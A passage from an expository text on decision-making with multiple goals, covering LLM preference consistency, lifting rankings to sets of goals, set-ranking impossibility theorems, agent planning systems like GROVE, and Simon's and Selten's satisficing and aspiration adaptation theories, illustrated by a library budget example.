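Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. Such rankings can combine to produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose one trustee on a board of three ranks the goals R, H, D, another H, D, R, and the third D, R, H. Two of the three prefer R to H, two prefer H to D, and two prefer D to R, so the board's majority preferences form a cycle even though each trustee's ranking is consistent. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as one with a single ranking, and often better.

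It is less clear that the extra rankings represent different values, because they also appeared in the factual tasks. For one model, the main ranking put Denver 41st of 50 cities by population, while two other rankings put it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from noise that affects several comparisons at once. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well but became less reliable with five, so the estimates of nearly five rankings for some models deserve little weight.

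A person might also ask a language model to fill in comparisons from a written description of what they want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether models' average numerical judgements in this role fit one stable utility measured in dollars, and reports that they don't. If the manager uses a language model this way, she should check its answers for circles, as she would her own, and confirm any answer that decides between her plans.

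Consistent answers may also fail to predict behaviour outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) obtained rankings from seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of unseen choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could improve their work. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, but those questions still asked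 the models to choose.

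## Choosing among sets of goals that cannot all be reached

The library manager's judgements compare single goals, but her budget of 10 won't cover all four, so she has to choose among sets of goals. If she takes each judgement to hold when all else is equal, her judgements already put some sets above others. To compare one large goal with several small ones, she needs a further rule for turning a ranking of single goals into a ranking of sets. Economists and computer scientists call this lifting the ranking.

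### A lifting rule

The computer scientists Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, compare two sets by ignoring whatever they have in common. Set X is at least as good as set Y if every goal found only in Y is beaten by some goal found only in X:

$$X \succeq Y \iff \text{for every } y \in Y \setminus X \text{ there is some } x \in X \setminus Y \text{ with } x \succ y$$

The roof with the evenings, {R, H}, is better than the evenings with the archive, {H, D}, because the sets share H and R beats D. The rule puts {R, H} and {R, D} above all her other feasible sets, as do her judgements read with all else equal. Both leave these two sets unranked against each other, because she has never ranked H against D. The rule ranks 26 of the 28 pairs among her eight feasible sets, and a judgement between H and D would settle the other two.

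Dastani and van der Torre assumed that the agent had ranked every pair of desires, but the rule doesn't require this. If the relation among single goals is transitive, the relation among sets is too, even if the agent hasn't ranked some pairs of goals.

They also applied the rule to the desires that a decision leaves unreached. For unconditional goals this makes no difference, because the goals that only X reaches are the ones that only Y misses. It does make a difference when a desire is conditional. Suppose the manager wants to open the library in the evenings and wants a guard on duty if it is open then, and she ranks the second desire higher. Opening without a guard leaves the higher desire unreached, while staying closed leaves only the lower one unreached, so she should stay closed. If she had compared the desires she reached, she would have opened without a guard, because that reaches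 one desire and staying closed reaches none.

### One large goal against many small ones

Dastani and van der Torre acknowledged that their theory rests on several ad hoc choices. The most questionable feature of the lifting rule is that a single goal can outweigh any number of lesser ones. This hardly matters while the roof costs 6, because the manager can add the evenings or the archive to it. But if the builder raises the quote to 7, the manager can't combine the roof with anything else and has to choose between R alone and H with D. Under the rule she repairs the roof, and would do so even if the other set contained twenty more goals, as long as each ranked below the roof.

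To get the same results by adding up values, the manager would have to make each goal worth more than all the lesser goals combined. With twenty goals in strict order, the top one would be worth more than 262,144 times as much as the bottom one. That may be reasonable if the roof is about to fall on the readers. If the roof only leaks, the rule is too strict, and she will notice that she leaves money unspent (3, in this case) and passes over modest goals year after year.

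Other rules give different answers, and most of them need more information.

| Rule | What it needs beyond the ranking | Choice when the roof costs 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting rule | Nothing | Roof |
| Counting goals | A fixed way of dividing goals up | Evenings and archive |
| Points for position | A complete ranking and a scale of points | Depends on the scale |
| Adding values | A value for each goal, measured from a true zero | Depends on the values |

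Counting ignores the ranking, and its result depends on how the manager writes her list. If she replaces "roof" with "north slope", "south slope" and "gutters", the roof wins by three goals to two. If she awards points by position instead, the result depends just as much on the points she chooses. Suppose she puts H above D and awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from the top. The roof then gets 3 points, the same as the other two goals combined. If she awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the roof loses by 4 to 5, although the ranking is the same.

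Adding up the goals' values avoids both problems, but only if the sizes of the numbers are meaningful and the goals don't affect one another's value. Her ranking of single goals is consistent both with values that favour the roof and with values that favour the other two goals together. She can choose without a full set of numbers by deciding whether she prefers the roof or the other two and adding that judgement to her preference relation.

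### What Kannai and Peleg proved

In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that two attractive requirements on a ranking of sets can contradict each other. Whether the result applies depends on what a set stands for. The theorem is about sets from which one item will come about, with the agent having no say in which. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) distinguishes this case from two others, in which the agent gets everything in the set or picks one item from it.

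The manager would face it if the council asked her for a shortlist of projects and promised to fund exactly one, without saying how it would choose. Two requirements then seem natural:

- Dominance: adding a project that is better than everything on the list improves the list, and adding one that is worse than everything on it makes the list worse.
- Independence: if one list is better than another, adding the same new project to both doesn't reverse their order.

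Kannai and Peleg showed that when six or more projects are strictly ranked, no complete and transitive ranking of all possible lists meets both requirements.

Geist and Endriss give a short proof in which the projects are numbered from 1, the best, to 6, the worst. Dominance and independence together make any list exactly as good as a list of only its best and worst members. If we start with the worst member alone and add the middle ones from the bottom up, each addition improves the list, by dominance. If we then add the best member to both the worst one alone and the longer list, independence makes the full list at least as good as the pair. The same argument from the other end shows that it is no better.

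Now suppose that {3} is better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle members makes {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. But the second list adds a better project to the first, so this breaks dominance. Since the ranking is complete, {2, 5} must be at least as good as {3}, and so better than {4}. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 5} at least as good as {1, 4}, and filling in the middle members makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. But the first list adds a worse project to the second, so this also breaks dominance.

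The proof depends on completeness to infer that {2, 5} is at least as good as {3} from the fact that {3} is not better, so it does not apply to an agent that can leave the pair unranked. Maly (2021), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, gives an incomplete ranking that meets both requirements. In this ranking, one list is at least as good as another if its best member is at least as good as the other's best and its worst is at least as good as the other's worst. The theorem is therefore one reason to allow gaps in the ranking.

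Conflicts can remain even when the ranking has gaps. Suppose independence requires that if one list is strictly better than another, it stays strictly better when the same project is added to both. Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved that three projects are then enough for a contradiction, with or without gaps. By dominance, {2, 3} is better than {3}, so adding 1 to both makes {1, 2, 3} better than {1, 3}. But dominance also makes {1} better than {1, 2}, so adding 3 to both makes {1, 3} better than {1, 2, 3}.

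Neither result applies to the manager's original problem, because she gets every goal in the set she chooses. Dominance would be a mistake there, because adding the evenings to the roof improves her plan even though the evenings rank lower. The lifting rule satisfies even the strict form of independence, since it ignores shared goals. Kannai and Peleg's theorem would not apply to her shortlist either, because she has only four projects and the conflict begins at six. Maly reports that even with six projects, leaving out the one list that contains just the two worst makes a complete ranking possible.

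It is hard to tell by intuition which requirements are compatible. Geist and Endriss had a computer search about a million combinations of 20 published principles, with up to eight objects, and found 84 impossibility theorems. One of them contradicts an earlier paper's claim that a particular set of principles was consistent.

### Using adopted plans as a filter

A lifting rule compares sets of goals that are all available to the agent at once, but proposals usually arrive one at a time. The philosopher Michael Bratman suggested that the plans an agent has already adopted should limit what it considers next, and he worked on the idea for planning programs with David Israel and Martha Pollack. According to *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on planning agents, Bratman treated an agent's intentions as a "filter of admissibility", so the agent considers only options compatible with them. The agent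 can leave the details of its plans until later, which avoids planning for circumstances that may never arise.

Once the manager commits to the roof, she has 4 left, so she can reject any proposal that costs more than 4 without weighing its merits. This rules out the branch, but she still has to choose between the evenings and the archive.

The result depends on the order in which proposals arrive. If the branch comes up first and she adopts it, she has 3 left, and the filter blocks the roof, the evenings and the archive, all of which she ranks above the branch. Agents that use a filter therefore need a way to override it when a much better option appears.

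If the override triggers too rarely, the agent keeps turning down goals it prefers to the ones it is pursuing. A manager could check for this by reviewing a sample of rejected proposals. If the override triggers too often, every new proposal reopens the whole plan, and the agent spends its time deliberating and finishes little. The right setting depends on how fast circumstances change and how much time and effort it takes to reconsider, so an agent has to adjust it from experience.

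### Goals in order of priority

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, described an agent that reconsiders its goals after every event. It keeps all its goals in strict order of priority, including goals that conflict, and works down the list to decide which to pursue. Let $C_0$ be the set of futures that the agent's knowledge allows, and $G_n$ the futures in which it meets the goal at position n. Then

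$$C_n = \begin{cases} C_{n-1} \cap G_n & \text{if some future belongs to both} \\ C_{n-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent takes on each goal that is compatible with the ones it has already chosen. It keeps the others on the list as inactive goals.

In one example, someone wants most to be rich, then to get a PhD, then to be happy. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so she chooses to be rich and happy. Then she goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. The PhD becomes an active goal and, because she ranks it above being happy, she gives up being happy. If she had deleted the PhD from her list when it first conflicted with being rich, she could not have returned to it after the bankruptcy.

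The library manager could use this method if she put H above D. She would take the roof, add the evenings and find that neither the archive nor the branch fits. Twenty goals form more than a million sets, but she would need only twenty checks. A single check may still be hard, and Khan and Lespérance set aside how long the reasoning takes. She would end up with the set that the lifting rule ranks highest, so this method is just as strict about large goals.

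The method requires a complete order. Khan and Lespérance criticised an earlier system by Steven Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka that allowed goals of equal priority. In that system, an agent's chosen goals could change after an unrelated event, because the agent resolved the same conflict differently the second time. A manager like this might hire an electrician in May for the evening lights, then cancel in June to buy a scanner. This is a good reason for her to remember earlier choices, but a weak reason to force her to rank H against D, because she could leave them unranked and still not switch without a reason.

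Even with a complete order, the agent can be fickle. In the bankruptcy example, it stops trying to be happy, although it could still be happy and never decided to give up that goal. Suppose the roof quote rises to 11. The manager can't afford the roof, so she starts on the evenings and the archive. When the quote falls back to 6, the roof becomes active again and one of the other projects must stop. A builder who changed the quote every month could keep her starting and stopping the same work all year. Khan and Lespérance accepted that their agent may waste resources by optimising its goals at every step, and presented the agent as a model of ideal rationality.

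### More goals than resources

So far each goal has required a fixed amount of resources, but the amount needed for a set of goals often depends on how the agent carries them out. Leask uses the example of a Mars rover that has to collect as many rocks as it can during the Martian day and bring them back to a container. To add numbers, suppose two rocks lie in the same direction, 4 and 5 units away, and the rover can travel 12 units before dark. Separate trips would take 8 and 10 units, so a program that adds them up will give up one rock. But the rover can collect both on a single trip to the farther rock and back, which takes 10 units.

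The manager can make the same mistake. If the roof costs 7 and the evenings cost 4, they seem to exceed her budget by 1. But an electrician may be able to use the roofers' scaffolding to install the outside lights, and if this saves 1, she can afford both. An agent that checks its goals separately will drop such a goal too early, and its records will contain no sign of the mistake.

Even with fixed costs, shortcuts can miss the best set of goals. One popular shortcut is to take goals in order of value per unit of cost. Suppose the roof is worth 10 and costs 7, while evening opening is worth 6, the archive is worth 3, and each of these costs 4. The manager takes evening opening first because it gives the most value per unit of cost. She can then no longer afford the roof, so she adds the archive and gets a total value of 9. The roof alone would have given her 10. Taking goals in order of priority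 works here, but if the values were 6, 5 and 4, she would take the roof and get 6, when the other two goals together would have given her 9. With four goals, she can compare all the affordable sets. A computer can do the same for twenty, given their values and costs.

### Choosing among possible futures

Leask's system, GROVE (Goals Reified Over Valid Executions), avoids pricing goals separately, because it chooses among complete ways of carrying out the agent's plans. Each goal has one or more plans, and a plan consists of actions and smaller goals with plans of their own. The program chooses what to do next as follows:

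1. It expands the plans for each goal until only actions remain.
2. It combines the actions for different goals into single sequences in every possible order, including sequences that serve only some of the goals.
3. It discards any sequence in which one action undoes something that a later action needs.
4. Among the sequences it can carry out from where it is now, it finds those to which no other is strictly preferred.
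5. It takes the first action of one of these, observes what has changed and starts again.

The preference relation can have gaps, so the manager could use it as it is. If she cares only about which goals she reaches, the roof is repaired in all her most preferred futures. Some of these futures also include the evenings, and others include the archive. Leask counts a goal as an intention if the agent reaches it in all of its most preferred futures. The manager therefore intends to repair the roof, and leaves the choice between the evenings and the archive open until she does something that makes sense for only one of them.

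GROVE handles these open choices rather casually. An earlier paper by Leask, Alechina and Logan, *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, mentions an agent that finds working in the lab and going home for dinner equally preferable. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) But the program checks only that neither future is strictly preferred to the other, so it picks either one whether the agent finds them equally good or can't compare them. A person who couldn't compare them might want to find out more before acting.

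The program doesn't need a separate filter to stop it from constantly switching plans. Work already done leaves less work to finish a plan, so an agent that prefers futures requiring less work tends to carry on. Leask illustrates this with a café robot that has picked up a cup when a customer cancels a coffee. The robot keeps the cup because it can use it for the next customer's tea. GROVE can also resume an interrupted plan where it stopped, whereas an agent built on an earlier model by Harland and colleagues has to start the plan again if it has dropped the goal in the meantime.

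The two versions of GROVE treat past work differently. Leask and colleagues had the agent rank whole sequences, including the steps already taken, and keep as much completed work as possible. In the thesis, the agent ranks only what remains to be done, and may abandon a half-finished plan for a better one. The later version is more sensible because money the manager has spent on the roof is gone whatever she does next, so she should compare the cost of finishing the roof with the cost of the alternatives.

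GROVE takes the preferences between futures as given. Leask shows that a programmer can supply them by subtracting the cost of the actions in a sequence from the value of the goals it reaches, but this requires the numbers that a preference relation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When there are too many futures

The number of sequences grows very quickly. Three plans of five actions each can combine into 756,756 sequences that keep each plan's actions in order. Leask therefore proposed a bounded version that generates sequences at random and acts on the best one it finds.

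Let p be the chance that a random sequence is both free of clashes and good enough, for instance among the best 5 per cent. Let l be the average length of a sequence and b the number of actions the program has time to simulate. It can then try b/l sequences, and the probability of finding at least one acceptable sequence is

$$1-(1-p)^{b/l}$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of random sequences are free of clashes and 5 per cent of those are good enough, so p = 0.03. If each sequence has 15 actions and the program has time to simulate 1,500 actions, it can try 100 sequences and has a 95 per cent chance of success. If it has time for only 450 actions, it can try 30 sequences, and the chance falls to 60 per cent.

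The estimate is accurate only if p is, and the agent usually doesn't know p. Leask assumed that preferences follow a normal distribution and that the actions likely to cause clashes are scattered at random through the plans. Real clashes tend to cluster, as when every job in the library needs the same electrician. Identifying the best 5 per cent also requires the agent to place nearly all futures on one scale, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a relation with many gaps.

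Leask's formula for the share of sequences without clashes also seems to contain an error. In this model, a clash occurs when two risky actions are adjacent. Two ordinary actions, one from each of two plans, and a single risky action can be ordered in six ways, none of which can clash, but the formula counts only three as safe because it leaves out the different orders of the ordinary actions. Estimates based on it will therefore be too low when the agent has several goals.

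Random sampling can also make an agent erratic. If the program discards its results after every action, it may find a good sequence, take one step and then switch to a worse one because the next sample was poor. Leask suggests keeping the best sequence from the previous round and switching only if the program finds a better one. The program could also store a few alternatives in case the first choice becomes impossible, though it would need to check whether they were still as good as when it found them.

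### Comparing unfinished plans

An agent can often rule out a set of goals before it has planned the details. Leask describes research on identifying in advance which resources a goal will need under every available plan and which it might need under some. If two goals together are certain to need more resources than the agent has, it can't achieve both.

Suppose the manager has not yet chosen materials or suppliers. The roof may cost 5 to 8, evening opening 3 to 4, the archive 4 to 6 and the branch 7 to 9. The roof and the branch will cost at least 12, so she can rule out that pair. The evenings and the archive will cost at most 10, so she can certainly afford both. The roof and the evenings will cost between 8 and 12, so this is the only one of the three pairs for which she needs detailed quotes.

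She can also put optimistic and pessimistic bounds on values. Suppose the roof is worth 8 to 12 to her, evening opening 5 to 6 and the archive 3 to 4, and the values add up. The roof with the evenings is then worth at least 13, and the evenings with the archive at most 10, so if she can afford the first plan, she can drop the second without working out the rest of it. Without numbers, she could ask whether she would prefer the worst way of completing one plan to the best way of completing the other.

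Even when the bounds of two plans overlap, she can sometimes choose between them without planning further. The roof with the evenings is worth 13 to 18 and the roof with the archive 11 to 16. Both plans include the same roof, and whatever it is worth, the evenings add at least 5 and the archive at most 4, so the first plan is better. As with the lifting rule, she should leave out what the plans share before comparing them.

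If the bounds are too wide, they all overlap, and the agent keeps refining plans without being able to discard any. If an optimistic bound is too low, the agent drops a good plan early and never discovers the error, because it never finishes working out that plan. The manager can test her bounds by occasionally working out a rejected plan in full and checking whether the result falls inside them.

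## Setting target levels for goals with no common measure

The library manager has still not ranked evening opening against the archive. The rules for choosing among sets of goals either require that ranking or don't settle the choice between the two goals. Herbert Simon proposed a method that doesn't begin by ranking the goals. The agent sets an aspiration level for each goal, meaning a level it treats as good enough, and looks for an option that reaches all of them.

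### Simon's rule for several pay-offs

Simon gave each outcome s a list of pay-offs, $V_1(s)$, $V_2(s)$ and so on, instead of a single number. The agent sets a level $k_i$ for each pay-off. An alternative a is satisfactory if every outcome that might follow from it reaches every level:

$$V_i(s) \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } s \in S_a$$

In his example of choosing a job, suppose someone wants a salary of at least 40,000 and scores of at least 6 out of 10 for pleasant work and 5 out of 10 for climate (the numbers are invented). Three offers arrive one at a time.

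| Offer | Salary | Pleasant work | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60,000 | 3 | 8 |
| Second | 42,000 | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 55,000 | 8 | 5 |

The job seeker rejects the first offer because the work is unpleasant and accepts the second. They never have to decide how much salary a point of pleasantness is worth, which suits an agent that, as Simon argued, generally has no weights for such trade-offs.

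The rule doesn't determine which of two satisfactory options to take. Simon answered that people usually examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, so the result depends on the order. Here the job seeker never considers the third offer, which pays 13,000 more for pleasanter work in an acceptable climate.

The rule also treats every level as an absolute minimum. A job that pays 200,000 but scores 4 for climate fails, however good it is otherwise. Someone who would take that job anyway has set the level for climate too high.

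Simon used the same rule for two other problems. In a committee, each pay-off belongs to a different member, and an option is satisfactory if every member can accept it. Under uncertainty, each pay-off belongs to a different possible outcome, and the level is a minimum that the agent wants to be sure of getting.

### How search changes the levels

No option passes if the levels are too high, and nearly all of them do if the levels are too low. Simon suggested that an agent's levels rise when it finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it has trouble finding them. A job seeker whose first five offers all pass might start asking for a salary of 50,000, and one who has rejected twenty might settle for 38,000. Over time, these adjustments tend to leave a few satisfactory options. Simon called the principle vague and suggested only that one might measure the difficulty by the cost of information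 or the size of the search.

An agent can also respond to failure by widening its search. The job seeker might keep the same target levels and apply in other towns, and the manager might look for a grant before she gives up an evening. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening its search instead of lowering its target levels.

He didn't say which level to lower first. If no job meets all three, the job seeker has to choose whether to give up some salary, some pleasantness or some sunshine, and that choice looks very much like the comparison the rule was supposed to avoid.

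### Aspiration adaptation theory

The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten dealt with this problem in a theory published in German in 1962. Selten's *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996) gave a more formal version in English, and a revised paper followed in 1998.

In the lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) defended the approach by pointing out that checking preference judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem. He concluded that people can't satisfy the axioms of expected utility. This conclusion is too strong, because NP-completeness concerns how the work grows with the number of judgements, and the manager can check four goals in a few minutes. But the approach is useful even to someone who rejects Selten's argument.

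It has five parts:

- **Goal variables** are the quantities the agent wants to control, such as a firm's profit and market share. The agent has no rate at which it would exchange one for another.
- **A grid** contains every combination of levels. Each goal variable has its own scale of separate levels, and the agent's current target is one point on the grid.
- **A feasibility test** tells the agent whether it can reach a given point. It doesn't know in advance which points are feasible.
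- **An urgency order** specifies which goal the agent tries to raise first, which second, and so on. The order can differ from point to point.
- **A retreat variable** is the goal the agent lowers when its target is not feasible.

The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from a target, often last period's, and tests it.
2. If the target isn't feasible, it lowers the retreat variable by one step and tests again, until it reaches a feasible point.
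3. From a feasible point, it tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that isn't feasible, it tries the next most urgent.
4. When it can't raise any goal by a step, it stops and carries out the plan for that point.

Selten compared the feasibility test to a firm's top managers asking a department whether it can deliver a certain result. The managers don't need to know what prices the department would set.

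Suppose the council pays for the library's roof separately and gives the manager 10 for evening opening and the archive, both of which she can now pursue in steps. Opening one evening a week costs 2 and digitising one batch of documents costs 3, so h evenings and d batches cost 2h + 3d. She starts from last year's levels of one evening and one batch, (1,1), which cost 5.

At (1,1) she considers evening hours more urgent, so she tests (2,1). It costs 7, so she moves there. At (2,1) she considers digitising more urgent and tests (2,2), which costs exactly 10. She moves there but can't go further, because a third evening would raise the cost to 12 and a third batch to 13. She therefore plans for two evenings and two batches.

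The next year her budget falls to 8, and she can no longer afford (2,2). Evening hours are her retreat variable, so she gives up one evening and moves to (1,2). This costs 8, her whole budget, so she settles there.

This happens only if her urgency order changes between (1,1) and (2,1). If evening hours had stayed more urgent in the first year, she would have moved from (2,1) to (3,1), at a cost of 9, and stopped with 1 unspent.

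### The comparisons it still requires

When the manager raises hours at (1,1), she chooses (2,1) over (1,2), although she could afford either. At (2,1) she chooses (2,2) over (3,1). Urgency is therefore a preference, but only between neighbouring steps, and she never has to say whether evening opening as a whole is better than the archive as a whole. The computer scientists Rosenfeld and Kraus describe these as "local procedural preferences" in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*.

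She also has to choose the goal variables and know that, all else equal, more of each is better. A budget of 10 allows 14 combinations, which form 91 pairs. The assumption that more is better ranks 49 of them. Of the other 42, she judges only two as she raises the targets. Those two are also easier to judge than the original pair, because she can picture a third evening and a second batch of documents more clearly than two whole projects.

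But her local judgements can contradict each other. When she was raising her targets, she chose (2,1) over (1,2). When the budget fell to 8, she could have kept either combination, and she gave up an evening, which meant choosing (1,2) over (2,1). If she had started from (1,1) with a budget of 8, she would have ended at (2,1), so the same budget leads to different plans depending on what she did the year before. She may have a reason for this, such as a cataloguer she has already hired, but the theory doesn't require one. She can find such contradictions by writing down the pair she compared in each urgency judgement and each retreat, and looking for reversals.

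### The monopoly experiment

Selten, Sabine Pittnauer and Martin Hohnisch tested the theory by asking people to run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. They first summarised the results in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), then reported the full study, with 63 participants, in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (2012).

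The players had to earn as much profit as possible over the whole game. They knew which variables influenced which others, in what direction, and whether the effects were delayed, but not how large the effects were. In each period they chose their own goal variables, such as profit, product quality or brand awareness, and set a level for each. The software showed them whether their levels were feasible and whether they could improve on them. They could change their goals and levels as often as they liked, so the software didn't force them to follow the theory.

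Nearly everyone pursued several goals at once. Selten reported that 92 per cent of the goal lists in force at the end of a period contained more than one variable.

Participants whose success was at or above the median changed their goal variables less often than the rest, and persistence with goals was strongly correlated with success. This doesn't show that persistence caused the profits, because someone who is already making money has less reason to change goals.

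Participants also tended to earn more the more often their goals let them control all three of current profit, investment in quality and spending on advertising. A firm in this market could raise its current profit by neglecting quality and advertising, but it would lose customers later. The most successful participant, who earned more than 94 per cent of the highest possible profit, had goals covering all three in every period, while the least successful had them in few periods or none. Sticking with goals that left out quality would presumably not have helped.

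Many participants reached a steady state, in which their levels hardly changed for several periods, and they tended to earn more than those who didn't. Some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable steady state. They had noticed that an agent that stops as soon as it can't raise any goal may be stuck at a point worse than another it could reach. For example, a manager at (3,1) who would prefer (2,2) has to give up an evening to get there, but the theory lets her lower a goal only when her current target isn't feasible.

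### The investment experiment

A second experiment put people in charge of a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Selten's German slides on the study, *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung*, describe two groups of 68 economics students. One group set goals and levels, while the other entered the amounts to borrow and invest directly. The institution began with 100 units of its own capital and ran for up to sixty periods. Before defaults, its safer investments returned 11 per cent and its riskier ones 25 per cent. In normal periods, an average of 6 per cent of the safer investments and 14 per cent of the riskier ones defaulted. In a crisis, the averages rose to about 20 and 61 per cent. Participants didn't know these rates in advance, only that at least one crisis was very likely and more than two were rather unlikely.

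One available goal variable was the highest pair of default rates at which the institution would stay solvent. To set its level, participants had to decide how bad a crisis they wanted to survive, but they didn't have to estimate how likely it was. The manager could set a similar level for her repair fund, such as enough to cover two wet winters in a row.

Selten derived three predictions from the theory and measured how often the participants' behavior matched each one. Because a vague prediction is easy to satisfy, he subtracted from each prediction's success rate the share of all possible changes that it allowed.

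| Current levels | Predicted next step | Followed by participants | Allowed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and improvable | Raise exactly one level | 80.0% | 13.1% | 66.9 points |
| Not feasible | Lower exactly one level | 77.4% | 13.1% | 64.3 points |
| Feasible but not improvable | Carry out the plan | 85.9% | 6.2% | 79.7 points |

This is good evidence that people adjust one level at a time. But the predictions don't specify which level people will adjust, so the figures don't test whether they have a stable urgency order. An agent with a complete utility function might also explore its options one step at a time.

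The evidence that the procedure improves decisions is weaker. Before the first crisis, participants who entered amounts directly tended to take more and more risk, while the risk taken by those who set goals stayed roughly level. Selten suggested that a run of quiet periods encourages people to take risks, but that having to set explicit goals reminds them that they have learned nothing about crises. Among participants who stayed solvent, those who set goals earned 347.6 on average, compared with 258.2 for those who entered amounts directly.

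However, 51 per cent of the group that set goals became insolvent, compared with 44 per cent of the other group. Chance could explain that difference, but comparing only the survivors may favour goal setting because a smaller share of that group survived. When Selten included everyone, the averages were 188.6 and 167.8, and he noted that the standard significance tests did not apply.

### Programs written by students

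Selten presented the theory as a starting point that experiments would probably modify. In 2009, Rosenfeld and Kraus looked for signs of it in programs that computer science students had written for two tasks, each with a best solution that a program could calculate.

For the first task, 41 students wrote programs to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a shop cost 15. The best policy was to buy as soon as the price fell below 789, no matter how many visits remained. Fourteen students tried to write the best program they could, and 27 tried to imitate how they would shop themselves. The first group's programs spent 828 on average and the second group's spent 835, compared with 789 under the best policy.

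Three judges agreed that about 30 of the 41 programs followed the same pattern. These programs bought at once if the price was below some limit, but after a certain number of shops they took the cheapest offer so far. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpreted the initial focus on price as urgency and the later acceptance of a higher price as retreat. But Simon's simpler idea of a single target level that falls during a long search explains the pattern equally well.

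For the second task, another 57 students wrote programs to set the price and quality of a monopoly's product. Average profits were over 30 per cent below the best possible. The judges found elements of the theory in about 44 programs, but about half of these adjusted only one of the two variables and set the other by a fixed rule, which Rosenfeld and Kraus called a trivial case. The judges also disagreed about many programs. One found 9 that searched for a price and then for a quality, while another found 23. Rosenfeld and Kraus acknowledged that neither task tested how people handle goals they can't compare, because both tasks had a single measure of success.

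This study classified strategies but didn't test whether the theory predicts what people will do. In *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning*, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011) conceded that the judges might have been biased, and went on to test predictions. In the television task, a rule based on the theory predicted people's choices very accurately, even with little data. Rosenfeld and Kraus also studied negotiations, including one in which an employer and a job candidate could reach 1,296 different agreements on salary, duties, hours and benefits. Standard learning programs predicted the negotiators' behaviour poorly, and adding statistics about how people adapted their aspirations made the predictions significantly better. The theory is therefore useful for designing programs that negotiate with people. It is less clear that negotiators reason this way, since other statistics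 about their habits might also have improved the predictions.

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, extended the classification to nearly 70 people who described their strategies in words and to more than 100 negotiations between people. They again found key elements of the theory in the large majority.

### Are the levels arbitrary?

Critics can object that the agent's choice depends on levels that nobody has justified. In the library, last year's levels can determine this year's plan. With a budget of 10, a manager who starts from (1,1) can end only at (2,2) or (3,1), depending on her urgency order. She would end at (5,0), with no digitising, if she started from (4,0), and she would stay at (0,3), with no evening opening, if she started there.

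Simon replied that agents correct the levels through experience, lowering the ones they can't reach and raising the ones they reach easily. *The role of aspirations and aspirations adaptation in explaining satisficing* (Schwartz, 2008) uses in-depth interviews to examine what influences people's aspirations. Feelings and circumstances both affect them, and success tends to raise aspirations for profit, though the relationship is more complicated than Simon's principle suggests.

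So people's levels have causes, but that doesn't make them the right levels. Correction by experience also stops too early to solve the manager's problem, because at (5,0) she has spent her whole budget and has no reason to change anything. She can run the procedure from several sets of starting levels. If it always ends at the same plan, her starting levels don't matter. If it ends at (5,0) from one set and (2,2) from another, she knows which two plans to compare directly.

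### Can a satisfactory choice be dominated?

A satisfactory option may be worse than another available one. Simon considered a seller who regards any price above 15,000 dollars for a house as satisfactory. Both 16,000 and 25,000 pass, but a rational seller would prefer 25,000. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, as in the day-by-day sale in his appendix, and that extra money may matter so little above a certain price that treating all such prices as equal is a fair approximation. Neither reply applies to a seller who has both offers at once and could use the extra 9,000. That seller should take the higher offer, since the two prices have a common measure.

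With several goals, one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the manager wants at least two evenings and one batch. The option (2,1) meets these target levels, but (2,2) is also possible with her budget of 10 and dominates it.

Güth (2008), in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, showed that an agent never has to accept a dominated option to reach its target levels. He wrote about payoffs in different possible states of the world, but the reasoning also works for goals. If an option that reaches every target level is dominated, the option that dominates it is at least as good on every goal, so it reaches every level too. If the agent has finitely many options, it can keep switching to a dominating option until it reaches one that nothing dominates.

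Selten's procedure does this because the agent stops only when it can't raise any goal. Testing one goal at a time is enough. If a reachable point with more of either goal dominates (2,1), the manager can also reach the point one step higher on that goal alone, because a target only sets a minimum. The procedure can miss only improvements smaller than a step. At (3,1) the manager has 1 left over, which she might use for a third of a batch if she divided her scale more finely.

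People who set levels without such a procedure often do worse. Güth reviewed investment experiments in which participants named a level for each possible state of the market. No money depended on these levels. Usually no more than half of the participants chose an investment that met their own levels. Almost none satisfied his standard of optimality, which requires an undominated choice and levels as high as that choice allows.

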